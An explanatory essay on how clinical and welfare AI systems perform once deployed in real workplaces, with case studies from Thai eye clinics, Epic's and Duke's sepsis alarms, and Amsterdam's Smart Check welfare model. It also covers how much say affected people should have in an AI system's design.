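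Turchi and colleagues usefully distinguish AI that supports most of a person's work from AI that helps with a small part of it. The first can reasonably require her to adapt to it, while the second is likely to be disruptive unless it fits in with the rest of her job. A radiologist who reads mammograms all day can learn the habits of a mammogram program, but an emergency nurse has many tasks besides answering a sepsis alarm. The map is based on workshops and a reading of the literature, and Turchi and colleagues don't test whether designers who use it build better systems. It also gives no guidance on which questions to drop when a designer has only two weeks and a small budget.

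### One alarm in two hospitals

The same alarm can be more or less useful depending on how common the condition is. Suppose an alarm goes off for 80% of patients with the condition (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95% of those without it (its specificity). Two hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients. The condition affects 1% of patients in the first hospital and 10% in the second.

| | 1% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
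|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 80 | 800 |
| False alarms | 495 | 450 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 14% | 64% |
| Patients missed | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of the condition when there is no alarm | 0.2% | 2.3% |

If the alarms are independent, a nurse in the first hospital has a 47% chance that her first five will all be false, compared with 0.6% for a nurse in the second. The first nurse may reasonably tell her colleagues that the system is useless, although both hospitals bought the same product with the same test results.

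She might still be wrong to ignore the alarm. If each check takes five minutes, the first hospital spends 48 hours checking 575 alarms and finds 80 patients, or 36 minutes per patient. That could be worthwhile for a condition that kills quickly. But if the staff start ignoring half of the alarms without being able to tell which ones matter, the alarm will in effect catch 40% of the patients instead of 80%. What Parasuraman and Riley call "disuse" can therefore begin as a reasonable conclusion from experience.

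Staff at the second hospital, by contrast, see mostly true alarms and may come to trust the alarm when it stays silent too. But patients who haven't set it off there are about ten times as likely to have the condition as those who haven't set it off in the first hospital.

A silent trial would reveal these numbers before staff formed habits in responding to the alarm. The first hospital could then raise the alarm's threshold, accepting more missed patients for fewer false alarms, or have one person check the alarms for everyone. The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both sites, which is doubtful given the record of real sepsis alarms.

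### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google's AI could find signs of this damage in a photograph of the eye with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to see how the system worked there.

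Before the AI, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an eye doctor in batches that covered several weeks. Results typically came back one to two weeks later. When an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message instead and got an answer within days, or occasionally hours. These nurses were already sorting cases by urgency, a practice that a flow chart of the screening programme could easily have left out.

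Google's developers had trained the AI on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain standard. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the AI rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing rejected photographs. The images also had to be sent over the internet, and one nurse said her clinic had managed only 10 patients in two hours, though people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

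Sending these patients to a specialist was a reasonable rule. According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, screening programmes usually refer patients with unreadable images because about half of them have significant eye disease. The study's human readers rejected between 3% and 27% of images, so the AI's rejection rate was within the human range. A nurse who thought a rejected image looked healthy could easily have been wrong. But if the same share of patients had disease in Thailand, about half of the trips would have been unnecessary.

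*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed each unreadable image alongside the patient's medical records before any patient had to travel. This spared some patients a journey but used more of the specialists' time, the scarce resource the AI was supposed to save.

A silent trial on the clinics' own photographs would have revealed the rejection rate before launch, but no accuracy test would have shown the trouble that rejections caused patients or one reason nurses valued the AI. Several nurses said that doctors dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. These nurses hoped to use the AI's results to back up their own readings when senior colleagues disagreed.

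A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients. The AI was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, and 31.5% of patients needed a referral for eye disease, unreadable images or poor vision. A clinic could not have worked out from the accuracy figure how many appointments to book. Specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study doesn't show how the clinics would manage without that check.

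### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, included a sepsis alarm in its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model behind the alarm. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model's sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two out of three patients with sepsis, and that only 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUC was 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

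Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the hospital stays that Wong and colleagues studied, and at that rate the invented alarm would be right more than half the time. Rarity was therefore not the main reason for the 12%, even though that figure resembles the first hospital's in the invented example. A hospital that only noticed its nurses complaining about false alarms couldn't tell whether the cause was a rare condition or a poor model, and the remedies are different.

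At other hospitals, the same model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction models did worse in outside tests than Epic had reported, and that the results varied widely.

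The first version of the sepsis model used the same fixed weights everywhere. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released a second version in November 2022 that trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This looks like a large improvement, although the two versions were tested on different patients and with different definitions of sepsis. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the model produced a great many alerts, most of them false. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally, plan how staff will handle false alarms and find ways to silence some alerts.

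Even a local test can understate the burden on staff. The model scores each patient repeatedly, but many evaluations count each patient only once, for instance by using the patient's highest score. If a patient without sepsis sets off three alerts, the nurse is interrupted three times, but such an evaluation records only one error. An evaluation may also count an alert as a success even if it arrives after the doctor has started antibiotics, when it is too late to help.

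### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own sepsis alarm, Sepsis Watch, and introduced it in the emergency department in 2018. Mark Sendak and colleagues described the project in 2020. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the risk scores on a tablet and phones the responsible emergency doctor about patients at high risk, so the doctors don't get alerts directly from the system.

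Officially, the nurse's job is to pass on a message. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", studied the project with Elizabeth Anne Watkins and found that the nurses did much more. They looked through a patient's record before phoning so that they could tell the doctor more than the score. They tried to call when the doctor could listen, and they chose their words carefully because a nurse from another department was in effect telling a doctor what to look for in his own patient. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work". The project's designers had not planned most of it, but without it the doctors might well have ignored the calls.

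These were mainly studies of how people worked, so they can't establish that the nurses' efforts saved lives. They do suggest that the nurses' work is part of the system, so a hospital that copied only the software would not reproduce it. Relying on work that nobody has written down is also risky, because a manager who sees only "phones the doctor" in the job description may decide to save money by sending an automatic text message instead.

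### Language models outside the laboratory

With language models, the user's question is also part of the context. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy when tested alone. Volunteers who consulted the chatbots did worse than people who used a Google search, because of how they phrased their questions. Although this was still an experiment, the problem appeared once ordinary people had to supply the facts.

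The results of a trial also depend on who tests the tool. Bloomberg's *Google Taps AI to Revamp Costly Health-Care Push Marred by Flops* (2024) reports that a nurse, Nini Loomis, tested a Google-powered tool that summarises a patient's record for the next shift. She found a potentially life-threatening omission in the summary for one of her own patients. The summary is meant for a nurse coming on shift, who might not have known that anything was missing. A trial in which staff review only summaries of patients they already know could therefore make the tool look safer than it is.

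The most informative field study so far is of AI Consult, the tool Penda Health uses in Kenya. Robert Korom and colleagues published it in 2025, before the randomised trial, and it covered 39,849 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics. The software also ran for a comparison group of staff who could not see its signals. At first, roughly 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red signal, the most serious kind, so the warnings were making little difference. Penda then had colleagues coach the staff and gave them feedback on how they used the tool, and the share fell to about 20% among those who could see the signals.

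The model was therefore only part of why the tool worked. A cleared red signal may partly reflect better notes, as may the grades in the later trial, and OpenAI took part in the study. However, doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found about 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool.

Other uses have much less evidence. Nearly all evaluations of language models for matching patients to clinical trials took place under controlled conditions, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026).

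### Is local study too slow?

Beede and colleagues visited their 11 clinics over eight months. A supplier that serves hundreds of hospitals can't do that at each one, and by the time it finished, the model might be out of date. Delaying a system's use can also harm patients. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so if an alarm does speed up treatment, postponing its use for a year of fieldwork would lead to more deaths.

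Qian adds an economic version of the objection. A system adapted to one organisation's records and routines may fit better, but it costs more to build and maintain and is harder to move elsewhere. A general model from a cloud provider costs less at first and is easier to replace, but staff may have to spend more time checking its output. The cost of fitting the system to the site may thus shift from the developer to the users without falling.

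Epic's second version is a partial solution, because software can do the local training at every hospital without a team of observers. The new version seems to have improved accuracy, but it didn't settle who should respond to the alerts, and staff still received too many of them.

Some local checks are also much quicker than eight months. In the invented hospital where 1% of patients have the condition, a silent trial would produce 100 alarms after about 1,700 patients. The hospital could then estimate the share of true alarms to within about 7 percentage points, so it would soon know that most were false. Estimating how many patients the alarm misses takes far longer, because only about 17 of the 1,700 would have the condition. If the alarm caught 14 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 60% to over 90%. A short silent trial can therefore justify rejecting an alarm that is false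 too often, but it can't show that an alarm is safe to rely on.

Suppliers could study a few contrasting sites in depth and give later sites a short list of things to check. The Thai study already showed that lighting matters, so a new clinic can test for this without eight months of observation. It can take 200 photographs in its own room, run them through the AI and count the rejections. It would still have to ask its nurses what happens to a patient whose image the AI rejects, and whether a doctor will take their call.

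## Who should have a part in the design, and does it change the result?

The people who use an AI system or live with its decisions should have a part in the design questions that affect them or that they know something about, which are seldom all of the questions. In practice, they mostly comment on a design that others have already settled. Their comments have changed some systems, but there is little evidence that the changes led to better decisions.

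### Who pays for which mistake?

In 2019 Amsterdam's city government began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that needed investigating. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the existing process. A caseworker read each application and could pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

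A needless investigation intrudes on the applicant's privacy and perhaps leaves her without money for weeks. A missed error costs the city money and can put the applicant in debt if she later has to repay the benefits. The city projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. So honest applicants benefit from fewer investigations, while those who filled in the form wrongly may benefit from an early one. Investigators want cases that are worth their time, and caseworkers might lose part of their job to the model.

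Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 applications contain a serious error. With a high cut-off, the model flags 50 applications and finds 20 of the errors. With a lower one, it flags 150 and finds 27. The lower cut-off therefore finds seven more errors but leads to 93 more needless investigations, or about 13 for each extra error. A city treasurer might accept that, but a single mother waiting for her first payment probably wouldn't. A more accurate model would reduce the number of needless investigations for each extra error, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off, and a data scientist who sets it alone decides for both the treasurer and the applicant.

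### Three arguments for taking part

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes involving stakeholders because it may lead to better outcomes from involving them because it may be the right thing to do. The first motive covers two arguments that need different evidence, so there are three arguments in all.

One argument for involving stakeholders is that they know things designers don't, as the Thai nurses knew about the poor light in their clinics. To support this argument, a study would have to show that designers changed the system because of what stakeholders told them, and that the changed system did better in a test than the original.

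Another argument for involving people in the design is that those bound by a decision have a claim to a say in how it is made. This is a moral argument, so it could hold even if their involvement didn't improve the system. Evidence can only show whether people had any real influence, and whether those whose views did not prevail still accept the outcome.

The last claim is that people are more likely to use a system they helped design. A good test would give the same system to two groups, only one of which had helped design it, and compare how much each group uses it months later. But more use is good only if the system is good, and a nurse who helped design a poor sepsis alarm may trust it more than she should.

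The table applies the three arguments to a system like Smart Check. The entries are judgments, and others might fill in some of them differently.

| Design question | Who knows something designers don't | Who has to live with the answer | Whose cooperation the city needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a model at all | Applicants, caseworkers | Applicants, caseworkers, taxpayers | Caseworkers |
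| Which facts about a person to use | Applicants, caseworkers | Applicants | Caseworkers |
| Where to set the cut-off | Investigators | Applicants, taxpayers | Investigators |
| How the screen shows a flag | Investigators | Investigators, and applicants indirectly | Investigators |
| Which programming library to use | Nobody outside the team | Nobody directly | Nobody |

None of the arguments justifies involving everyone in every design question. The argument that people have a right to a say applies most widely, but it is strongest for questions about whose interests count and has little to do with programming libraries. The argument that involving people makes them more willing to use the system is the most limited, because an applicant can't decline an investigation, so the city doesn't need her cooperation. An agency that involves people only to get its system adopted therefore has no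 reason to include those with the most to lose.

### From being told to being able to refuse

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. The bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, give citizens no real part in the decision. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because people may speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are the only rungs on which citizens share or hold the power to decide.

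At about the same time, researchers in Scandinavia openly took the workers' side and began working with trade unions on the computers arriving in factories and offices. In Norway, a project with the metalworkers' union led to agreements that gave workers information about new systems and a say in introducing them. In the UTOPIA project of the 1980s, Nordic graphic workers tried out page-layout tools as cheap mock-ups before anyone built the software. These workers knew the job, and their unions could bargain with the employer. Welfare applicants may know just as much about applying for welfare, but they can't put pressure on a welfare agency by going on strike.

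Delgado and colleagues distinguish four degrees of participation in AI projects. Designers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussions of options that are already defined, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process and decide its outcome. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a framework for journalism, replaces the ladder with a grid that separates the depth of participation from its scope. This is useful because a person may have a veto over one question and no say in the others. Caseworkers who design every detail of a screen have deep influence over a small part of the system, while a council that can only approve or reject the whole system has broader but less precise control.

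### How far do AI projects go?

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI.

| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Stakeholders helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leads chose who took part | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Stakeholders helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
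| Stakeholders had input on the model, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Stakeholders could rule out AI | 0 |

So participants could often discuss how the system would explain a score, but rarely what it would predict. The zero in the last row is partly because the researchers searched for AI projects, and a team whose participants talked it out of using AI may never have published a paper about designing an AI system. The figures also come from published research, so they are weak evidence about companies that don't write up their methods.

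Interviews with 12 of the papers' authors suggest that many wanted to go further. Those in companies had to meet management's targets, and academics had to publish quickly and find the next grant. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but added that this was better than nothing. Another admitted that the team had started with the people who were easiest to contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit.

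*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) is just as limited. It proposes building AI from components that different groups contribute, which might give those groups a claim to govern the result. But the researchers assembled and ran the test systems themselves, and they say they did not put collective governance into practice.

### Models that vote on food deliveries

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the most thorough attempts to let stakeholders shape the algorithm itself. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops and canteens report surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation such as a food pantry to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. A dispatcher may handle over 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers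 tended to think of the ones they had used recently.

The charity wanted a program to recommend recipients, but the people affected had different interests. Sending food to the nearest pantry saves volunteers time, but it can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less because donors are often in wealthier areas. The researchers recruited staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations, and built 23 models of how they would choose recipients.

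Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. Software learned a scoring formula from these choices. Most participants then wrote a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who finished the whole process, ten picked the learned formula as the one that represented them better.

For every donation, each model ranks all the possible recipients. The program combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives *m* − 1 points to the first of *m* options, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. Nearly all participants thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

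The table shows the rule at work on a made-up choice between three pantries. For simplicity, everyone in a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | Points for nearby pantry A | Points for pantry B | Points for neediest pantry C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Donors | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total points (votes × points) | | 103 | 130 | 67 |

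Pantry A has the most first-choice votes, but B wins because no group ranks it last. The rule favours compromises, so the largest group doesn't always get its first choice. A dispatcher then sees the top 12 recommendations and makes the final decision.

Lee and colleagues ran the program on 1,760 past donations. The half of the recipients that got the least food received about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers. The program also sent more food to poor areas, and the median trip was 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

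The comparison doesn't show that participation improved the result, because the researchers tested the program only against the dispatchers and random choice. Random choice spread the donations even more evenly, though it ignores need. A programmer who had never met a volunteer could also have written a rule that accounted for distance, poverty and the last donation. To isolate the effect of participation, Lee and colleagues would have needed to compare the program with one that experts designed alone. The test also used historical data, so we don't know whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

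There is better evidence that the charity learned from the process. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied, and some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee wondered whether she had mainly been hearing from people who complain. Eight participants came to view the charity more favourably or sympathetically, and four felt more motivated to work with it. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that staff gave little weight to poverty. A charity that wants only goodwill from the process might prefer to hide such disagreements.

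The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One employee gave priority to poor areas when she wrote a rule, but to travel time when she compared pairs of options, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model based on her comparisons. Designers can't assume that people's preferences are fixed before they are asked.

The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. Relying on staff is understandable for decisions about delivery routes, but clients may know better than anyone whether the food runs out before they reach the front of the queue.

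*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences, as all these methods do, isn't enough for democratic control. Participants rank the options they are given, which someone else has usually chosen. The objection is partly met in this case because the researchers took the features from earlier interviews with stakeholders. But participants still couldn't use a ranking to propose, say, that the charity hire a driver for distant neighbourhoods.

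### When participants question the tool

For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people. They explained how American agencies use risk scores like Allegheny County's, then asked whether agencies should use them at all. The participants included 14 parents affected by a child welfare agency, as well as caseworkers, lawyers and others. Some were both parents and workers. The researchers worked independently of any agency.

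Of the 32 people who answered a survey question about outcomes, 19 disagreed that current tools would improve them, five agreed and eight were neutral. Many parents and workers thought the agencies punished families who needed support, and expected the scores to make this worse. One mother said that parents already had to fight the agency and would now have to fight a computer too. Workers feared that managers would blame them if they disagreed with a score and a child was then harmed.

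Some objections contained knowledge that designers need. The head of a private agency, who had been in foster care herself, pointed out that six earlier cases may mean the agency failed to help a family six times, whereas the model treats them as a sign that the family is risky. Designers can't tell from the data which reading is right, because both predict another case.

Participants also suggested different tools, such as software that uses the same records to evaluate agencies and caseworkers, or that advises teachers and doctors when a family needs a service instead of a report. Others wanted no new technology and proposed giving money directly to families or improving caseworkers' training. But one official who licenses care providers thought that scores based on the right data could reduce bias while larger reforms were under way.

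The workshops show that people answer differently when they can reject the tool, but not how common these views are. The researchers recruited through their contacts and an organisation for affected parents. Only one participant had been in foster care and one was an adoptee, and the study excluded anyone under 18. The children the scores are supposed to protect were therefore barely represented, and their interests may conflict with those of a parent under investigation.

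Affected people can also be wrong about what a tool will do. In the later Colorado trial, children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when social workers saw a score, so at least one such tool probably did some good. The trial is better evidence about injuries than parents' predictions are, but hospital records don't measure a family's distress when an official searches their home, so parents are the better source on what an investigation is like.

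No agency had promised to act on the workshops, so they could not directly change a system. People can also oppose a system without being invited into its design. Stapleton and colleagues mention that parents and teachers in St Paul, Minnesota, organised and blocked an algorithm for predicting which children might end up in the juvenile justice system.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted people its model would score. Its Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the model, Smart Check, to the council in late 2021 and explained the data and the tests for bias. After further meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It said that using factors such as age was discriminatory. It also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent,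 so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate.

The city removed age and some other variables but carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the council would probably never have approved, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. But the council's argument about proportionality doesn't depend on emotion, and anyone can check it against the numbers.

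Removing the variables did not remove the bias. In a test in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, although it didn't use nationality as an input. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city's data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training, which seemed to solve the problem. They had also tested the caseworkers, who had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

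In the pilot, which began in April 2023, the model labelled real applications as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. Accounts of the results conflict, but both indicate that the city could not show the model was free of discrimination. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, but that the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by journalists who obtained the model and its data, found that it was still biased and no more effective than caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center reports that the remaining biases included one against women.

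In November 2023 an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, recommended ending the project, and the responsible alderman stopped it that month. The city council agreed in April 2024.

The Participation Council clearly changed the model's inputs, but it is harder to say whether it changed the final decision. The city's platform credits the council with raising concerns that city councillors later shared, but the pilot's results and the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal might have been enough to end the project on their own. The council was probably on the "placation" rung of Arnstein's ladder, where advisers can recommend but officials decide whether to listen. If the council had held a veto, it would have ended Smart Check more than a year before the pilot. The city would then have learned less about the model and about its caseworkers' own bias, but applicants would have been spared an experiment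 that their representatives had rejected. Dropping the model sent applicants back to those same caseworkers, so stopping was also a design decision that helped some people and hurt others.

### Participation-washing and other objections

Mona Sloane and colleagues popularised the term "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). An organisation that has held a workshop can claim the community's support even if it changed nothing. Some of the researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed replied that limited participation is still better than none. That is true when the advice leads to changes, but a token workshop can be worse than none if it quiets deserved criticism of the system. As a simple safeguard, organisers can state beforehand which decisions are open, then publish the advice and their response. Smart Check did fairly well on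 this, since anyone can read that the council said no.

Defining real participation is harder. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues note that participatory projects vary widely, from the food-donation algorithm to Turkopticon, a tool that workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform use to rate the people who hire them. According to Delgado and colleagues, Birhane's team also found no agreement on minimum standards for judging a project.

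Sloane and colleagues also object that AI developers depend on work they don't recognise as work, such as labelling data. Participants in design may also go unpaid, while researchers get publications and companies get a better product. One parent in the child-welfare workshops asked the lead researcher whether the study would help families or only his career. Organisers can answer part of this objection by paying participants. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, though a consultant would charge much more. Payment doesn't help people who keep giving advice that nobody follows, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results can cause "participation fatigue".

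The people who take part in the design may not resemble the people the system affects. In the Pittsburgh project, all but one of the participants were white, and volunteers needed a car and free time. Random selection, a common remedy, works badly when the affected group is a small share of the population. Amsterdam has about 35,000 welfare recipients among more than 900,000 residents, so a random panel of 25 would include about one. Organisers can instead invite more people from the affected group or turn to representatives. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) brought together municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil-society groups to map how a city's system worked. Ombudsmen know the rules and see many complaints, but they mostly hear from people who know how to complain.

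A supplier may have fixed the important choices before anyone local is involved. When a hospital buys a sepsis alarm, its nurses can't change what the model predicts, but they can help choose the threshold and decide who answers the alerts. Their advice is most useful before the hospital signs the contract, when it can still refuse to buy. The problem is greater with a general-purpose language model, because one supplier's choices affect many workplaces. One possible answer is to let people contribute separate components, as in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, but whoever controls the assembled system still has to hand over that control.

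### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act mostly requires organisations to tell people about a system, not to let them help design it. Under Article 26, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Organisations must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must identify who the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them, describe how people will oversee it, and plan what to do if harm occurs, including how to handle complaints. The Act's preamble encourages them to involve representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 doesn't require it.

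Like the Act's oversight requirements, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

National law can give workers more power. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, to introduce technology for monitoring staff's behaviour or performance. Welfare applicants have no equivalent power. A model like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, so a city would have to assess its effects on applicants' rights, but the city could still go ahead even if applicants' representatives told it to stop.
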